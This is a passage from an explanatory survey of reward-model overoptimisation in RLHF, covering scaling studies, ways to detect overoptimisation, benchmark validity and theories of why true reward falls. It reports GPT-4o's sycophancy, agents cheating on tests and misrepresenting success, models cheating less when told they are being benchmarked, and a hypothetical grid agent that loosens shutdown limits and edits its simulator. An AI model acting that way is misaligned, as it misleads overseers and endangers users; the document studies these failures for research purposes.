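In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as the proxy judges and a 32-billion-parameter gold model based on Reddit votes. They also checked the gold model's verdict against another judge. Some proxy judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on stories written by people, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached higher peak gold ratings. A proxy's accuracy on existing text was therefore a poor guide to how well it worked as a training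 reward.

The researchers had a different, larger language model compare the best stories from two of those settings. It chose the stories from policies trained with direct-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the gold model's ranking. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories from such a policy opened with the same line. The gold model compares two stories at a time, so it cannot penalise repetition across a collection.

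The 2026 scaling study is also limited because Aouad and colleagues did not train any policy by reinforcement learning. Best-of-n and reweighting can only select from responses that the reference policy has already written, and with 8,192 responses the divergence can't exceed 9 nats. Reinforcement learning can make a policy produce text that the reference policy would almost never write, and the most heavily optimised policies in the 2020 summarisation study reached a divergence of about 250. No one has yet shown that the relation between data and peak gain holds at such large divergences.

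Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on models that were not capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately, and they caution that the trends they found may break down for models that are. Developers can't check this directly on a deployed model because they have no gold score for it, so they have to look for other signs that the true reward has begun to fall.

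## Measuring overoptimisation without a known true reward

Developers who have no gold score need to compare the proxy reward with a second measurement, such as people's votes or the share of correct answers. If the proxy keeps rising while the second measurement falls, overoptimisation has probably begun. However, the comparison cannot reveal errors that both measurements share.

### Judgements from people

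In a blind comparison, people compare two responses to the same prompt without knowing which came from the trained policy and which from a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that the trained policy wins. Developers can repeat the test at several *checkpoints*, saved copies of the model from different stages of training, to see whether the win rate falls.

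Detecting a small drop in win rate takes many comparisons. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, the margin of error for the difference between two win rates near 60% is about 7 percentage points, so a drop from 60% to 57% could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,100 comparisons per checkpoint.

More votes do not help if voters' preferences differ from what the designers want. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, describes an example from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had reached second place. Meta had tuned an experimental version for these voters, and it gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. Meta's public version later ranked far lower.

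#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem the same month, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, in that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. These ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

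Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

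The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and testing. A larger test would have had the same bias. In its first statement, reprinted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blames an excessive focus on short-term feedback, which doesn't show how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

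The case shows that a proxy and a human check can share an error in a deployed product. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because OpenAI's account includes no scores from successive stages of training. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over qualitative concerns even if the A/B test results are good.

### Judge models and held-out reward models

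Developers often replace human voters with a *judge model*, usually a large language model, which picks the better of two responses. This lets them estimate a win rate for every checkpoint, but the judge has systematic preferences. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind, favoured long answers. In 2024, a model with 7 billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4 on it, although Lambert notes that the result did not hold up in real use. The maintainers of AlpacaEval and WildBench, a similar benchmark, added corrections for length.

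Researchers can test a judge by comparing its scores with another judge's. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used a small Llama model to provide the training reward and GPT-4.1 mini to evaluate the results, then had a version of Claude score 3,300 of the same responses. Claude and the Llama model agreed only moderately on the reward, with a Kendall's tau of 0.438. If there are no ties, they ranked about 72% of response pairs in the same order. Claude and GPT-4.1 mini agreed more closely on one of the evaluation scores, with a tau of 0.745, or about 87% of pairs. The reward was less clearly defined, since its prompt used a single sentence to describe what the user wanted to hear. Even high agreement can come from a shared bias, as it can between a gold model and a proxy.

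A *held-out reward model* is a second reward model that is not used to train the policy. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a reward model with 52 billion parameters on each half. Anthropic then optimised the policy against one of the models and scored the results with both.

Like other ways of splitting data, this misses errors that the two models share, such as a bias common to all the labellers. For example, assume that true reward has a variance of 1 across responses, and that each model's score is the true reward plus a shared error and an error of its own, each with a variance of 0.5. If these are all normal and independent, the shrinkage formula implies that a response scoring 4 above average on the training model has a true reward 2 above average, in expectation. The shared error and the training model's own error contribute 1 each. The held-out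 model has the same shared error but not the training model's own error, so its expected score for the response is 3 above average. The expected gap between the two models is therefore 1, half of the training model's expected overestimate.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the gap between the two scores to measure overoptimisation. But the gap estimates optimistic bias, and it can widen while the policy is still improving. A fall in the held-out score is better evidence that the policy has got worse.

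### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics, whether an answer is correct does not depend on labellers' preferences, so developers can check a policy against a standard that is largely independent of the reward model. In one informal experiment, a language model weak at mathematics wrote many solutions to each of a set of competition problems. The experimenter trained a classifier on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to other problems, used it to select the highest-scoring of n solutions, and checked the final answers. As n increased, the share of selected answers that were correct often rose at first and then fell.

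The experimenter then changed the selection rule so that, when the weak classifier gave several solutions nearly equal scores, the rule tended to pick one that a stronger model rated as wrong. The share of correct answers fell considerably before the weak classifier's scores changed much. Ordinary training is not designed to pick wrong answers, but the result shows how far accuracy can fall with little change in a weak classifier's scores.

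Checkable answers are an imperfect measure, because a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and automatic checkers make mistakes. A policy may also get worse at tasks that have no answer key, such as giving advice, while it improves at mathematics. Even on the task being tested, an average score can hide a problem. *CriticHack* (2026) optimised simulated robots against a reward model that judges images. The robots succeeded more often, but one specific kind of failure also became more common. Both changes could be observed because the simulator recorded what the robots did.

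### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result

All these checks require developers to optimise a policy first. Testing the reward model in advance would take fewer resources, and several public benchmarks are designed to do this. They contain prompts with better and worse responses, and a reward model's *accuracy* is the share of cases in which it scores the better response higher.

Early studies found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, tended to give worse results. DPO has no separate reward model, but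 the policy itself implies a reward for each response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found no clear relationship, within any one model size, between how accurately these implied rewards ranked responses and how often the policy won comparisons.

How well a benchmark predicts a reward model's performance depends partly on the method of optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark in which the reward model has to pick the best of four responses. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of responses chosen by best-of-16. But choosing among 16 responses moves the policy by at most 1.8 nats, so this result is weak evidence about heavy optimisation.

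With PPO, the benchmark was much less informative. Malik and colleagues trained a policy against 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy scored 54.1 on a set of other tasks, while a comparable model trained with DPO scored 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 all produced policies close to the DPO model when they were well matched to the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their figures don't show how far performance fell afterwards.

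One reason for the mismatch is that a benchmark contains fixed responses, often from other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during RLHF the reward model scores only responses from the current policy, and its accuracy on those may be quite different. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, although the size of these gaps affects the training updates. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that researchers who look only at benchmark results may overlook such calibration problems.

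#### Designing a benchmark around overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested directly whether benchmarks predict what happens under stronger optimisation. They applied best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples, or 5.9 nats, to mathematics problems, using 14 existing reward models as proxies and the correctness of the answer as the true reward. They then fitted the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to both rewards and calculated

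γ = (area between the proxy and true-reward curves) / (area under the true-reward curve).

A γ of zero means the curves coincide. Like the gap between two reward models, γ can be large before true reward starts to fall. For example, if true reward follows d(1 − 0.2d) and the proxy reward equals d, γ is about 0.48 at 1,024 samples, while true reward is still rising slightly.

Kim and colleagues compared γ with accuracy on 16 benchmark designs, which differed in the source of the correct and incorrect solutions and in how the researchers scored the comparisons. The table shows r², the share of the variation in γ that accuracy explained, for six of these designs and one of the study's two policies.

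| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of a GPT-4o solution in different styles | 0.21 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
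| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first design, which RewardBench used for mathematics, was almost useless. People wrote much shorter solutions than GPT-4 did, so a reward model could get a high score by preferring short answers. The best designs removed such clues and required the reward model to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones with several different kinds of mistake.

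The highest of 16 correlations, each based on 14 reward models, is probably somewhat too high. But several similar designs did well with both policies, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Kim and colleagues also found that the designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting results with PPO. One design with an r² of about 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. They therefore advise against designing a benchmark solely to predict γ. With so few reward models, though, the difference between designs could be due to chance.

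#### Why some errors matter more than others

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how much reinforcement learning against it raised the true reward, even when they measured accuracy on the training prompts. They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

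Their explanation is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, while the effect of an error depends on the policy. In their simplified model, training changes a response's score inside the policy (its logit) at a rate of

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

An error in a response's score therefore has little effect if the policy almost never produces that response. It is also usually harmless if the response still scores below the policy's average, since training then makes the response less likely.

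Some errors in the proxy even help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so the formula initially pushes up the mediocre response about 90 times as strongly as the best one. Training on the true reward can then get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1 avoids this delay.

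Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to ignore wrong rankings in which the worse response scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

Checking a reward model's reasons as well as its verdicts may better predict how the resulting policy performs. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, verdict accuracy correlated at only 0.366 with the performance of the resulting policies, while a score that also counted the soundness of the explanation correlated at 0.947. The reward models' accuracies all fell between about 73% and 76%, so accuracy barely distinguished them.

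Benchmark accuracy can rule out very poor reward models, and it predicts the results of light selection fairly well. It predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less reliably, so developers still have to train a policy and examine what it does.

### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

Language models working as agents use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, and success is often measured by an automatic test. Evaluators can compare the test result with a review of what the agent did. The *cheating rate* is the share of runs in which the agent broke the rules or passed the test without properly doing the task.

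A model's pass rate can be much higher than the rate at which it solves tasks honestly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reviewed 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. Cheating accounted for 15% of all runs and 37% of passes, so readers need to know whether a published cheating rate is a share of runs or of passes.

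Reviewers can also miss cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several methods of detecting cheating in programming tasks with human review. A judge model worked very well in clear cases, while adding hidden tests brought little improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

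The AI security company Gray Swan lists cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* as of December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. Average rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also varied widely among models from the same company. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. An average of 8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the others.

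A low rate of misbehaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Records of real use avoid this problem, though the correct outcome is not always certain. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

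#### Why a cheating rate does not identify the cause

A cheating rate measures how often agents exploit a score, not whether they learned to do so from errors in a training reward. NIST, the US standards agency, says models may pick up such strategies during reinforcement learning. But *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models can also learn to cheat from examples, without any faulty reward.

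A model trained on a flawed reward may not learn to exploit it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to train open models with exploitable checkers. The models learned very slowly, if at all, to cheat unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

The instructions given during a test also affect how much models cheat. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and warned them of the consequences, their overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although it rose for four of the models. Their training was the same in both cases, so the change came entirely from the prompt.

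Even if a faulty training reward causes the cheating, the fault may be a test that always accepts a certain shortcut, rather than estimation error from too little data. To find the cause, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with the original reward and with a corrected one, then compare their cheating rates at several stages of training. Public cheating rates usually cover only the finished model.

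## Why the true reward falls instead of levelling off

Independent, normally distributed noise in a proxy reward makes the true reward lower than the proxy predicts, but does not make it fall as optimisation continues. Such noise therefore cannot by itself explain why the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured rose and then fell. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ in the kind of error they assume and in how far they predict the true reward will fall.

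### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a measure can destroy its relationship to the goal.

| Variant | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for noise | An analyst picks the option with the highest estimate |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low above its design limit |
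| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that does not improve the goal | A teacher changes students' recorded grades |
| Adversarial | Others with different goals exploit the measure | In a popular story, people breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The regressional variant is the optimiser's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure, but normally distributed noise alone does not make the true reward fall. The causal variant can be equally mild. In Gao and colleagues' example, informative answers tend to be both long and good. If the reward model rewards length, the policy can add words without adding information, which wastes effort but need not lower quality. Gao and colleagues expect the extremal variant to cause most of the fall in their gold scores.

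### Responses unlike the training data

Answer length can also illustrate the extremal variant. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher at any length. Gao and colleagues saw this problem in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

Suppose that an answer of x hundred words has a true reward of x − 0.1x², and that the training answers are spread evenly between 0 and 200 words. The best straight-line fit is 0.07 + 0.8x. Within that range it accounts for 99.6% of the variation in true reward and is never wrong by more than 0.07. Outside the range it fails badly:

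| Words | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| 500 | 4.07 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 8.07 | 0.00 |

Testing the reward model on more answers under 200 words would not reveal the problem. The true reward in this example has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n, with length in place of distance from the initial policy.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies the general problem of a reward model that has a low error on the data distribution but produces a policy with high regret, which it calls an *error-regret mismatch*. It proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch.

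A reward model with a low average test error can still greatly overrate rare responses. Suppose its average absolute error is 0.001. If every possible response makes up at least 1% of the test data, the errors on any two responses add up to at most 0.1, so the policy that maximises the proxy has a regret of at most 0.1. The regret can reach 0.1 if, for example, the reward model overrates the chosen response by 0.05 and underrates the best one by 0.05. But if a harmful response makes up only one in 100,000 test cases, the reward model could overrate it by 10 and add only 0.0001 to the average error. A test error below 0.0001 would rule out that mistake, but not the same mistake on an even rarer response. Language models can produce so many different responses that nearly all of them are extremely rare.

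Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when developers regularise the policy, as they often do in RLHF. In the example, if the test data come from the reference policy, moving all the probability to the harmful response gives a KL divergence of ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 would subtract only 1.15 from a proxy reward that is too high by 10.

#### Worse than the best, or worse than before

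Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, so high regret does not by itself mean that the policy has got worse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises this objection to much of the theoretical literature and proposes two other points of comparison. *Baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. *Orthogonal value* is what they would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. Orthogonal value is usually far lower than baseline value, because human activity has already shaped the world to suit people.

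The same reasoning helps explain why moving away from the training data tends to make a policy worse. A reference policy already writes fairly good text, whereas most possible strings are gibberish. If the reward model's scores carry little information about unfamiliar responses, optimising a policy far enough against those scores will probably lose some of the quality it started with. The true reward would level off instead of falling if the overrated responses were as good as the ones they replaced.

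### Errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine how often a reward model makes very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Normal distributions are *light-tailed*. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

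For example, suppose that the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. Errors above t then average 1.5t. Let a new policy produce such responses with probability 1/√t and otherwise behave like the reference policy:

| Threshold t | Reference policy's share above t | New policy's share above t | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
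| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1% | 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a quintillion | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.03 |

The policy needs to exploit larger errors less often, so the divergence shrinks while the proxy reward grows. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the true reward does not change. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, by contrast, a divergence of 0.03 nats could raise the average error by at most about 0.26.

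The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training will find them. With a fixed penalty weight, Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which may let the true reward rise too. They are more worried about training with a cap on the divergence. A policy at the cap can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may produce worse ordinary outputs to do so.

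Heavy-tailed errors can also make the true reward rise and then fall under best-of-n. Suppose that true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the reward model scores 999 responses in 1,000 exactly. The remaining one triggers a fault that adds a huge amount, which varies so widely that true reward hardly affects which faulty score is highest. The selected response then has these average true rewards:

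| Samples | Chance that at least one response triggers the fault | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selection above a rising threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward falls back to its value under the reference policy. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment (2024)* finds that if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

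Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

#### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked normally distributed, while Starling's were harder to classify.

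Random samples rarely contain the most extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats but gain only about 0.026 in average reward. In the power-law example, a policy that exploited errors 1% of the time gained 150 with a divergence of 0.22 nats.

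These results suggest that errors in the two reward models are light-tailed, but they do not prove it, because the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. If the errors are light-tailed, heavy tails cannot explain overoptimisation in models like these. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 receive errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other scores are exact. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. If a developer keeps only responses with a proxy reward above 1, their average true reward is 0.74. If the developer raises the threshold to 4, the average drops to 0.32, because almost every response with such a high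 score is a mediocre one with a large error. (At much higher thresholds the average climbs slowly towards 1, and not to 0 as the paper states. It still can't grow without limit, as it would with independent normal errors.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculate the effect of dependence more generally. Let a be the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. If the two are jointly normal and the developer keeps only responses that score above a high threshold m, the average true reward is approximately

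m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Suppose the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The expected true reward then changes by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each one-point increase in the proxy score. With c = 0, this is the fraction in the shrinkage formula. It is negative if c is below −a, which is possible only if the error varies more than the true reward. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so responses with higher scores are worse on average. But this relationship is a straight line, so the expected true reward would fall from the beginning. For it to rise and then fall, the relationship must change at high scores.

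Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when the true reward is smallest. As the threshold rises, the average true reward approaches zero, the lowest possible value in their model. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a very large error is then a stronger sign of a low true reward. To predict the damage, developers would therefore need to know which responses receive the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

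### Proxies that leave something out

The true reward can fall even if the proxy contains no random error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse proxies that measure some of the attributes people care about and omit others. They assume the omitted attributes compete with the measured ones for limited resources.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, and the true reward is the sum of these four values. To represent users' limited attention, the sum of their squares is capped at 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

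Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being. If it treats the two measured attributes equally, and the two omitted ones equally, optimisation proceeds as follows:

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
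| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system gives up a little diversity for a large increase in revenue. Each further increase in revenue lowers diversity by more, because the squares in the constraint make it use more attention. When revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, raising revenue by 0.01 lowers diversity by about 0.07, but the proxy includes only the gain in revenue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true reward must eventually fall below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result does not depend on the optimisation algorithm. The second condition limits the damage in the table, where diversity and well-being can't fall below zero and the true reward therefore can't fall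 below 14.14.

It is less clear how well the model describes a chatbot. An answer can often become more polite without becoming less accurate. In those cases, leaving accuracy out of the proxy would do little harm. The model fits better when qualities compete, as thoroughness and brevity do.

### The point where the two rewards part

A policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so it can make one response more likely only by making others less likely. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit to give a geometric account of overoptimisation.

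Consider a policy that chooses among three responses, starting with equal probabilities:

| Response | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy's average reward is the sum of each response's probability times its reward, so each reward function has one direction in which the average rises fastest. For the proxy, that direction takes probability from C and gives it to A and B, with A receiving twice as much as B. Moving this way raises the true reward from 0.53 to 0.78, at which point C has no probability left. The policy can then raise the proxy only by moving probability from B to A, which lowers the true reward to 0.60 as the proxy reward rises to 1.

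Both rewards rate C as bad, so both rise at first, until the policy has stopped choosing C. Karwowski and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tasks with many steps, using how often the policy takes each action in each situation. They show that the true reward rises at first if the directions in which the two rewards increase are less than 90 degrees apart and the starting policy is not already at a limit of these frequencies. Each time the policy reaches a new limit, it changes direction and the true reward may begin to fall, though a fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

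Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule from this account. The developer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two directions. The rule stops training when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain in the proxy's best unrestricted direction. In the example, the angle is 34 degrees and the best gain is 0.75, so the threshold is 0.42. The first stage gains 0.75 per unit and the second only 0.14, so the rule stops training at the end of the first stage, where the true reward peaks.

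The rule is conservative because it allows for every true reward within the angle θ. If the true rewards of A, B and C were 1, 0.6 and 0, the same bound would stop training when the true reward reached 0.82, although further training would raise it to 1.

The researchers tested the account in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated reward functions. The true reward fell from a peak in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The researchers supplied the stopping rule with the angle between the proxy and true rewards, which developers of a language model would have to estimate. If their estimate is too low, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

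The geometry explains how the true reward can fall in a single case, but not why the average over many prompts falls. With independent normal noise, gains on other prompts would outweigh losses like the one in the example. The average falls only if the reward model systematically overrates bad responses.

### Too many outcomes to specify in advance

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about the true reward a proxy would need in order to be safe for an extremely capable system. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

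- Both rewards depend only on the outcome, and not on how the system brings it about.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment.
- The system then knows its environment and chooses exactly the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and are unrelated to which outcomes the system can achieve.

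The average true reward can stay above a safety threshold V only if the proxy contains at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. The term p is the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coin flips. The first lands heads with probability V, and the second with a probability close to the true reward that the system would obtain by maximising an unrelated reward function.

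The factor 1/p appears because a safe outcome doesn't help if the system can't achieve it. The designer doesn't know the environment in advance, so the proxy has to give high scores to safe outcomes that are achievable in each environment the system might face. If each outcome is achievable in only one environment in a million, the designer needs something like a list of a million safe outcomes.

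The bound is not always large. If V is 0.5, the second coin's probability is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues also give an example of a prohibitive requirement, in which describing one safe outcome takes terabytes and the designer needs millions or billions of such outcomes. These figures are rough illustrations.

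The assumption of independent true rewards is also very strong. It implies that judging one outcome gives no information about any other, yet reward models are useful because similar responses tend to have similar value. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a true reward, so that the bound depends on how often the system can reach a group. They argue that grouping would help little because similar outcomes are about equally achievable. But if the system could nearly always reach some member of a safe group, 1/p would be close to 1 and the requirement could be modest.

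In one example of the danger, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. The agent reduces outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. A less capable agent would probably fail to get its changes accepted.

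Marklund and colleagues also prove that weak optimisation can help. However little information the designer supplies, some proxy yields a better result than an uninformed policy if a strong enough penalty limits the optimisation. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. Together, the theorems predict that the true reward will rise and then fall, but they do not show where a given system would peak. Developers usually stop training a language model early and then fix its parameters. The paper leaves open whether such a model would behave like the exact optimiser in the theorem.

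### Which explanations the experiments can tell apart

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients in their fitted curves to different kinds of error. The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. They interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and the coefficient a as the effect of selecting for noise, and they attribute the coefficient b mostly to the reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which they interpret as a gain in robustness. This reading is plausible, but the experiments did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

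The growth of the proxy reward is evidence against very heavy tails. Under best-of-n, the highest of n normally distributed scores would grow roughly in proportion to d, as the observed proxy reward did. With the power law in the earlier example, going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 would nearly quadruple the highest score, while d would rise by only 30%. Kwa and colleagues also found evidence against very heavy tails in open reward models, but they note that OpenAI's models might have heavier tails than those. A best-of-n experiment also provides little evidence about responses rarer than one in 60,000.

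Distribution shift and omitted features are harder to separate. Under either explanation, more comparisons and larger reward models should reduce the fall, as happened in the experiments. Gao and colleagues treat a proxy that ignores relevant features as a similar failure. The true reward also falls under best-of-n, which selects only from what the initial policy already writes. Rare responses from that policy can therefore cause the fall, without the policy learning to write new kinds of text.

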